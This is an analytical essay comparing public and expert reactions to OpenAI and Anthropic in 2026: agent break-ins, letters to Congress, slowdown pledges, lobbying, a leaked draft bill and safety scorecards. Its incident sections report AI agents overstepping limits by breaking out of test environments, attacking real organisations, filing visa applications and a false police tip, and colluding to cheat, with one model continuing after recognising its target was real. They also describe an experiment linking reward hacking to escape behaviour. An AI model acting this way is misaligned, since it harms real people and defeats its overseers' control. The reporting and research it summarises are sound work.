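OpenAI's incident involved many more agents, but Anthropic's models entered more organisations. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of AI agents misbehaving, according to Defense One (2026). She had good reason to single it out, because hundreds of agents had organised themselves and some had sacrificed their own chances of success to help the others cheat.

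The difference in the models' behavior was smaller than the difference in scale. Anthropic had told Claude that its targets were simulated and that it had no internet access, so Claude had an excuse that OpenAI's agents mostly lacked. But in all four runs with Opus 4.7, the model eventually identified the company's system as real in its reasoning and continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

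The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a further incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), AISI said it considered this serious although it caused no real-world harm.

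Both companies disclosed more cases in the autumn. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most from May or June. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described several kinds of unwanted behaviour, some of it on US government websites. It rated these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and said their real-world impact was minimal.

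The number of published cases doesn't reliably show which company's agents behave worse, because each company decides how hard to look and what counts as a case. When METR called for independent investigations of the worst incidents, The Decoder noted that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR's proposal applied to every company and cited both OpenAI and Anthropic.

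### Anthropic's letter to Congress

On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to both companies to ask what had gone wrong. On 24 August, Anthropic told Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who had led the effort, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet.

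This was true in a narrow sense. Claude was trying to finish the hacking exercise it had been set, and Anthropic had found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. But the open connection explains only how Claude reached real systems, not why Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying one as real. Anthropic also knew by then about the British test, in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved with internet access that the testers had deliberately given it.

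A week after the letter, Anthropic publicly gave a different account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both problems in earlier system cards, which makes leaving them out of its explanation to Congress harder to excuse.

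One of the critics on the forums thought Anthropic had played down the incidents in its letter as far as it could without stating anything false, and compared the letter to the company's separate, weaker document for complying with SB 53. Ethan Perez, a senior Anthropic researcher, said publicly that the letter was a mistake and didn't reflect the company's best understanding. Some readers took this to mean the letter was an isolated error. Others thought Anthropic was behaving like any self-interested company dealing with a government.

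Nathan Calvin of Encode included the letter in his October list of complaints about Anthropic, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Mowshowitz, who reported the exchange, was delighted that Amodei had answered at length. He also called Anthropic "a frustrating company" and wrote that it could be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough.

Anthropic has since offered some evidence about why its incidents were milder than OpenAI's. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that let models earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly in the same simulations. Anthropic concluded that its work to remove such tasks from training was a major reason.

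That experiment is decent evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model dangerous, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained its models. Anthropic also admitted that its staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed tasks, and that this may have contributed to the July incidents.

### Did critics treat the break-ins alike?

Rep. Greg Casar, who is not a member of the AI safety community, put similar questions to OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. Twenty-nine lawmakers signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Casar's office also published a letter that described both sets of incidents and asked the Speaker of the House for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies.

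Casar wasn't satisfied with either reply. He told OpenAI he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of its investigation, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a statement from his office. The METR and Redwood investigation had left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

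Casar (2026) wrote back to Anthropic, calling its response "insufficient". The company had withheld the logs he wanted and hadn't fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internal models had escaped their containers in the past year. He cited OpenAI as the better example. It had published a full technical report, quarantined the research model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run. He asked whether Anthropic would do the same.

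Casar also rejected Anthropic's claim that it had found its incidents in a "proactive review", one of the main ways Anthropic had distinguished them from OpenAI's. He pointed out that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for telling the affected organisations within days. But it looked because OpenAI had disclosed its incidents first, as Anthropic acknowledged when it praised OpenAI for publishing.

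OpenAI's critics had a stronger case about outside scrutiny. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators allowed it to redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. The investigators reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. A forum commenter objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

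Two weeks later Anthropic announced more generous terms than OpenAI's. METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and wide access to transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. But when METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the company's internal report.

Both companies stopped some work. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented this as Anthropic doing what OpenAI had already said it was doing. In late summer, both a leading congressional critic and the press were comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, not always favorably.

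The legal consequences differed more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's staff had failed to escalate a warning in May, which makes the allegation more plausible. Anthropic seems not to have faced a similar suit, although it admitted relying largely on a single layer of defence. Either the scale of OpenAI's incident or the company's fame could reasonably explain the difference.

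The federal government reacted most sharply to Anthropic. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, and Philadelphia police said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that officials then declared that all AI companies must immediately report such incidents and repair the damage. The officials didn't explain how they would enforce this.

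The visa applications did far less damage than the Hugging Face attack. The State Department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. But the applications involved the government's own services and came after months of similar news about both companies. The new rule also covered OpenAI, so it's weak evidence that officials were harder on Anthropic.

Within the safety community, people mostly criticised each company for what it had done worst. They were more alarmed by OpenAI's agents, hundreds of which had cooperated, and more annoyed by Anthropic's explanation, which left out something the company knew. Cotra called OpenAI's incident much the worse of the two, but she was not lenient towards Anthropic, which she thought had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

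### What each company pledged on 30 November

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also begin a trial in which, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research once it has established that the model is safe.

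The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. He argued that even two weeks would prevent the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor as soon as its training ends. It would also give people some time to study the model first.

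A few hours later, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how far AI's abilities could exceed people's, with the limit rising as safety methods improved. The second would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each new threshold of ability. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report, describes both announcements in detail.

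| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| New limits on itself | Training delay of at least six weeks; 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research | Apparently none with a date or length |
| Other steps it reported that month | Holding back some public releases and the full internal use of one model; moving dozens of staff to safety and security work | Promising to pause training or delay release if a model falls short; holding up GPT-6.1 Astra |
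| What it wants for the industry | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, compulsory tests and audits, and government power to stop unsafe models | A rising limit on AI's abilities, and proof of safeguards at each threshold |

On that day, Anthropic committed to more than OpenAI. Anyone with inside knowledge could check whether Anthropic had started training early, but nobody could break OpenAI's principles until someone defined the limit and the thresholds. Anthropic is also giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which could help them check whether it started early. It can still end its trial whenever it likes, although it has promised to publish changes to the waiting period.

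However, it would be unfair to judge OpenAI only by its announcement. It had held back its largest planned training run in the summer, months before Anthropic's delay. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies agree on a common measure of ability, based on how well a model predicts text, and promise not to exceed a set level until their monitoring had improved. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had begun that summer to assess the risks of internal training and use.

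Anthropic's delay also somewhat supports Holden Karnofsky's claim that the company might still pause without having committed to it. But six weeks is far shorter than the pause he thought the old policy could have required.

### Who believed the pledges?

Most of the public commenters InfoQ quotes believed neither company. The report takes its title from a commenter under Amodei's post who hoped Google would crush them. One person told Altman that nobody cared and that OpenAI only wanted everyone else to slow down so its models would look less bad. Another suspected both companies of exploiting fear about AI, Anthropic to win a protected position from the government and OpenAI to get a freeze before it ran out of money.

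Others predicted that the companies would keep developing AI internally whatever they released. This is a fair worry about both, but Anthropic had at least addressed internal development. Its waiting period applies to its own research, and it had restricted internal use of one model. People who dismissed both announcements as theatre ignored this difference.

Anthropic had some support. One commenter compared the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which have little downside in normal times but could prevent a runaway reaction. The commenter argued that a short wait will do little harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

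David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic's Dario Amodei for seeking legislation that would burden smaller companies. That objection wouldn't apply to a company that only delayed its own training.

The most useful criticism came from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors don't have to stop.

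The estimate covers the training delay, not the 14-day wait or any effect on other companies. The delay directly adds very little time, but it could do more good than those extra days alone if OpenAI or Google followed Anthropic's example, or if Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious security problem.

The forecasters could make that calculation because Anthropic had specified a length of time. OpenAI's principles specified no delay, so the forecasters couldn't calculate a similarly embarrassing result for them. A vague proposal can avoid this kind of criticism even if it achieves less.

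These reactions don't support the charge that people excuse Anthropic. The public was about equally scornful of both companies although Anthropic had committed to more, and the forecasters showed how little time its main sacrifice would gain. But the reactions are poor evidence of how the safety community compares the two companies, because most of the people InfoQ quotes were strangers replying to famous executives, and the announcements were only days old in early December.

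## How was each company's lobbying received?

A pledge binds only the company that makes it, so both companies also lobby on laws that would bind everyone. Much of their lobbying concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress gets this power from Article VI of the US Constitution, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* explains. Preemption matters for AI because Congress hasn't passed a general law on AI safety, while California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. A federal law could raise standards across the country or replace the state rules with weaker ones.

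### The letters about SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would require safety testing for many AI models costing over $100 million to develop. In July, Anthropic proposed amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies for catastrophes they cause instead of deciding beforehand which precautions they must take. In August, legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, dropping a planned state agency for advanced AI and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

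On 21 August, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying or ambiguous. That same week, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle the subject. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised any of the bill's provisions.

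Safety advocates criticised both companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, and another former OpenAI researcher wrote publicly that the company's opposition to SB 1047 disappointed but didn't surprise them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, one reader asked for evidence that Anthropic had written the document, and found its passage about "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" particularly concerning. These are only a few reactions, but they don't look lenient towards Anthropic. It was much more favourable to the bill than OpenAI, and advocates still objected to the changes it wanted in return for its support.

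Amodei gave his side in a long post in December 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report, translates it in full. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it, and Anthropic wasn't yet large. He spent many hours a day for several weeks drafting alternatives himself and trying to soften the industry's opposition. An investor threatened him for not opposing the bill outright, but the attacks from safety advocates surprised him more. He thought many of them misunderstood the politics and had helped unite the opponents of AI regulation by pushing for too much.

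Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September 2024, which supports Amodei's belief that the original version had no chance of becoming law. But the concessions Anthropic had asked for didn't prevent the veto, so advocates who disliked them hadn't obviously misjudged the situation.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to preempt state laws on AI and adopt a voluntary federal framework instead. Companies would have avoided binding state rules without having to follow binding federal ones. States had 741 AI bills pending at the time, according to Fortune (2025), and many overlapped, so the industry had a reasonable complaint about complying with all of them.

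Anthropic was soon lobbying in the other direction. In May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. The lobbying annoyed White House officials.

Anthropic had resisted federal preemption, but it still drew criticism when it found fault with a state bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for the most advanced AI developers, that June. Anthropic complained that some key definitions were too broad or unclear. A writer on LessWrong accused the company of opposing and misrepresenting the bill, and told anyone working on AI capabilities at Anthropic to stop. The demand was severe, even though Anthropic had done much less than OpenAI to provoke it.

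By 2026 OpenAI was asking for more regulation. On 2 June it published a blueprint for a federal law, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would base the national rules on recent laws from California, New York and Illinois. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, lists what these rules would cover:

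- evaluating and reducing severe risks
- publishing safety frameworks
- independent assessments and audits
- detecting and reporting serious incidents
- securing model weights
- protecting whistleblowers
- accountability, including liability with no "blanket safe harbors"

In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer praised the three states for helping the country move towards a common baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). A year earlier, OpenAI had treated state bills mainly as a problem.

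OpenAI's lobbying in the states was less consistent with the blueprint. In April the company backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that limited when people could sue AI developers over large-scale harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill covered events such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. It protected a developer only if the developer hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. The bill would therefore have protected a company that was merely careless, though it was narrower than the blanket safe harbour that OpenAI rejected two months later.

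OpenAI and Google also disagreed with Anthropic over a proposal in Massachusetts, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. OpenAI's blueprint had endorsed independent assessment in general, so OpenAI may have disagreed with Anthropic about the details, or about whether states should impose such a rule at all.

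### Subpoenas and political donations

OpenAI also made legal demands that its critics considered intimidating. In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its change of legal form. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence, to several nonprofits that had criticised the change, including Encode and The Midas Project.

That October, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to serve a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 when he was served. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. Tyler Johnston said The Midas Project had received a similarly broad demand although it had no part in the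 lawsuit. Kwon's explanation therefore fits Encode better than The Midas Project.

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Anthropic isn't known to have done anything comparable, so this criticism can't show a double standard. The episode also makes other comparisons harder, because it gave two of the most active watchdogs a personal reason to distrust OpenAI.

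Political donations are easier to blame on the wrong person or company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. The money is his own, not OpenAI's. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that Brockman strongly opposed Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, in a congressional primary in June 2026. OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, so people at OpenAI funded both sides of the race.

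In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Amodei has said that the company funded opposition to Leading the Future. Safety advocates who dislike the aims of Brockman's donations can consistently welcome Anthropic's donation. But people who object to AI companies spending money on elections have a better case here against Anthropic than against OpenAI, whose president and employees spent their own money.

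### The Anthropic bill that leaked

In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed laws that went beyond transparency requirements. Its central idea, according to The Next Web, was that governments should have the power to block dangerous AI deployments. Anthropic wanted existing state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal (Quartz, 2026). Advocates therefore had a public standard for judging what the company asked for in private.

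They got the chance on Friday 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

#### What the draft would have done

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

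Anthropic took the numbers from SB 53, a California law that uses them to define the risks companies have to plan for, but its draft used them to limit when the government could step in. The word "imminent" might have mattered even more, because officials could know that a model was able to help someone make a biological weapon and still struggle to prove that an attack was close.

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would check the models and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but a company could still decline to rehire an evaluator after a bad result. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors need a licence. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the AI evaluators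 could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department couldn't block a model on its own authority, even after a damning evaluation. It would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the company, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

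The draft also preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not laws on child safety or civil rights. Under the draft, no other federal agency or official could suspend a model, and Hashim reported that state legislatures and courts couldn't do so over catastrophic risks either. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. This objection was the most damaging because Anthropic had publicly asked for governments to have the power to block models, and its private draft might have left them with less power to do so than they already had.

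#### The reaction

Zvi Mowshowitz published a critical post the next day. On Monday, Hashim wrote in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that the draft made Anthropic's safety-first pitch "ring hollow". He compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim also linked to criticism from Bores, the candidate Brockman had opposed. On Tuesday, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive.

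Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, objected that the system would be hard to improve later. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, and with state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim found this indefensible because one of Anthropic's co-founders had recently said that AI might be improving itself entirely on its own the following year.

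Hashim credited the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on security and on AI that automates AI research. He also saw why Anthropic might fear arbitrary orders, since the executive branch had targeted the company. Mowshowitz noted that the government had already blocked Claude Fable 5 that year in an improvised and damaging way. Both writers understood Anthropic's motive but still thought the company had put its own protection ahead of the public's.

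Some critics think any leading AI company will end up resisting regulation or bending it in its favour. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that companies at the frontier have to do so because investors and suppliers of computing power force them to maximise profit. The draft fits this theory well. The 2025 campaign against federal preemption and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fit it less well.

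#### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic began by defending the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Within three days, Anthropic had changed its tone. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He acknowledged that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

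Cimino conceded less about blocking models. He said officials could abuse such a strong power, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He compared the arrangement to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this inadequate. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains, whatever else it might prefer. He also used Cimino's comparison against him, noting that US workplace safety law lets a court order an immediate halt to a dangerous practice without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to stop a model at once and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI would be permanent.

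Amodei admitted more in his December post. According to 凤凰网's translation, he took final responsibility for several mistakes. He wrote that Anthropic shouldn't have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that the preemption was too broad. He also said he hadn't read the text. He explained that congressional offices had asked for the framework in legal form, and that he saw the draft as a quick, practical response to them. If Anthropic had seriously been trying to pass a bill, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had done with SB 1047 in California.

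This explanation is believable but a weak defence. Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by saying that it gives the company influence over policy. Lawmakers had asked the company what its ideas would look like as law, and they had no reason to treat its answer as a rough sketch that the chief executive hadn't seen.

Amodei also insisted that Anthropic advocated the same things in every setting as in its published proposals. His own admission about preemption contradicts this. In June the company said publicly that state rules should give way only to an equally rigorous federal law, but the draft overrode more state rules than Amodei himself could justify. He now says that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

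He argued more convincingly that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody forces it to explain itself, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more careful and often stricter. This is a good reason to have court review, but it doesn't explain why the court should hear about the harm from blocking a model and not the harm from releasing it, or why nobody else should be able to act.

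### OpenAI's blueprint had an easier reception

OpenAI's blueprint from June is the closest equivalent to Anthropic's draft. Both proposed giving up state laws in exchange for a federal safety law.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Public outline | Confidential bill text |
| Outside checks | Independent assessment and auditing | Self-certified evaluators, whom companies could pay |
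| Blocking a model | Not among its seven listed elements | By court order, for an imminent catastrophe |
| State laws | Congress preempts those on frontier safety | Congress preempts those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and states can't suspend models over catastrophic risk |
| Mowshowitz's response | Could be acceptable if the details are good | "Unacceptable and troubling" |

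Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI's plan could in principle be the "Minimum Viable Deal", the least that someone trying not to die could consider accepting. The blueprint seems to have provoked far less anger than there was in October. Judging by the proposals alone, this looks unfair to Anthropic, whose draft at least gave the government a way to block a model.

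Part of the explanation is that OpenAI published an outline, while Anthropic wrote a bill. The blueprint's summary of OpenAI's framework didn't cover how auditors would qualify or what a court would have to consider, so critics couldn't object to either. Mowshowitz's approval depended on details that might have turned out as bad as those in Anthropic's bill. The more specific company gave its critics more to object to, as had happened with the slowdown pledges in November.

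The four months between the proposals also affected how they were received. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public during that time, and Hashim argued that stronger laws had become politically possible. Mowshowitz said in October that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he would "now" reject even if its terms were good. He had raised his standard since June, and the higher standard would have counted against a new proposal from OpenAI too.

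Bullock's objections don't depend on which company is involved. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reviewed Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft of what became the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted so many state laws. He had already made this complaint about the strongest bill in Congress, so he had no reason to exempt Anthropic from it.

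The backlash is good evidence against the claim that safety advocates won't confront Anthropic. It started within one day and won a promise of changes within three. The critics also rejected an excuse that a lenient observer would have accepted, that the draft was only a partial and preliminary version of what Anthropic wanted. Calvin's anger is especially strong evidence because OpenAI's subpoena had given him strong reason to prefer Anthropic, its main rival.

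The objections to the draft are weaker evidence against milder favouritism. The draft threatened state laws that some of these critics had worked hard to pass, so even people inclined to go easy on the company would have objected. Reactions to less serious lobbying are a better test. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 and its reservations about the RAISE Act both drew criticism, very harsh in the second case, though only from a handful of forum writers.

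Advocates were also able to react to Anthropic's draft only because someone leaked it. Amodei says that most of the company's work on legislation happens in private, and OpenAI presumably lobbies privately too. Safety advocates who believe that Anthropic privately pushes for stronger laws are mostly relying on the company's own account. In October, the one private text they got to read was weaker than what the company had said in public.

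## Does Anthropic's record justify gentler treatment?

Most people must judge Anthropic by its public actions because they will never see its private lobbying. A public record much better than OpenAI's would give them good reason to suspect Anthropic less. If the two records are close, something else must explain most of any difference in how people treat the companies. Watchdogs have tried to compare the records by asking the same questions about both companies.

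### The scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence from company documents, news reports and a survey that both Anthropic and OpenAI answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged them. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C 2, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and OpenAI second with 2.28. The gap is about the difference between a C+ and a B-.

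| Area | What the experts graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The published policy | B- | C+ | 0.4 |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, whistleblowing rules and record | B | C | 1.0 |
| Information sharing | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | B+ | B- | 0.6 |
| Risk assessment | Tests of current models, in-house and outside | C+ | C+ | 0 |
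| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, incidents, privacy, military use | B- | C | 0.7 |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | D+ | D+ | 0 |

The letter grades in the first three areas depend mostly on what a company has written down or disclosed. Anthropic leads OpenAI by an average of 0.67 points in those areas, but by only 0.23 in the other three, which are closer to conduct. The division is rough, because the governance grade also covers how companies have treated whistleblowers, but the difference suggests that most of Anthropic's advantage comes from its documents and disclosures.

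Anthropic's lead in conduct comes entirely from its score on current harms, and some of it may reflect ChatGPT's popularity. The reviewers pointed to a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. A product with far more users will be involved in more tragedies even if it is equally safe for each user. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also pointed out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

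The framework grades also call for caution. The reviewers knew that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, and one wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still gave Anthropic the higher grade, largely for its detailed definitions and thresholds, although OpenAI's framework required a halt at its most dangerous level. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, but gave Anthropic credit for having a Responsible Scaling Officer. An earlier critic thought too much depended on that officer and the chief executive, so the reviewers may have been kinder to Anthropic on this point.

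Disclosure helped Anthropic's grade for information sharing. Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts, the standing instructions its models receive, and a specification of how the models should behave. OpenAI publishes only the specification. But OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that outsiders finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute then told OpenAI to assess risks earlier. Anthropic hadn't disclosed the timing, so the institute couldn't make the same complaint about it.

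The reviewers also held OpenAI's "connection to super PAC Leading the Future" against it, although the money is Greg Brockman's own. The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true.

One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. Nothing suggests that she graded unfairly, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check. If all seven reviewers graded every area, one reviewer could have created the whole gap only by marking OpenAI about 2.7 points too low in each area, which is hard to believe. If only three graded each area, marking it about one letter grade too low would have been enough.

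SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, found an even smaller difference in 2025, when it gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%. It rated no company better than "weak". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI also assessed twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The researchers assessed what each framework commits the company to do, so a company could score well with a thorough framework that it ignored.

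The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its framework grades, so those grades aren't independent of SaferAI's results. SaferAI's 2025 scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

The 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has a similar problem, because its evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before both companies disclosed their agent break-ins and before Anthropic's draft bill leaked. The 2025 edition put Anthropic first in every area, but the 2026 edition already puts OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers.

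### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

Nathan Calvin of Encode made a less formal assessment in October 2026, as he criticised Anthropic's response to the leak. He asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and listed nine things it had done or said in the past year:

- building an in-house team to design chips
- making deals for $500 billion of computing power
- letting Claude "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks
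- spending heavily on computing power to speed up AI research
- dropping the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy
- writing a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance
- sending Congress a misleading letter about the break-ins
- commenting that "you can't do safety from second place"
- circulating the draft bill

Dario Amodei replied publicly. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei called the first four ordinary business, defended the next two as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the last three better. Amodei also seemed to think some mistakes are acceptable, since a company that never made any would be too cautious.

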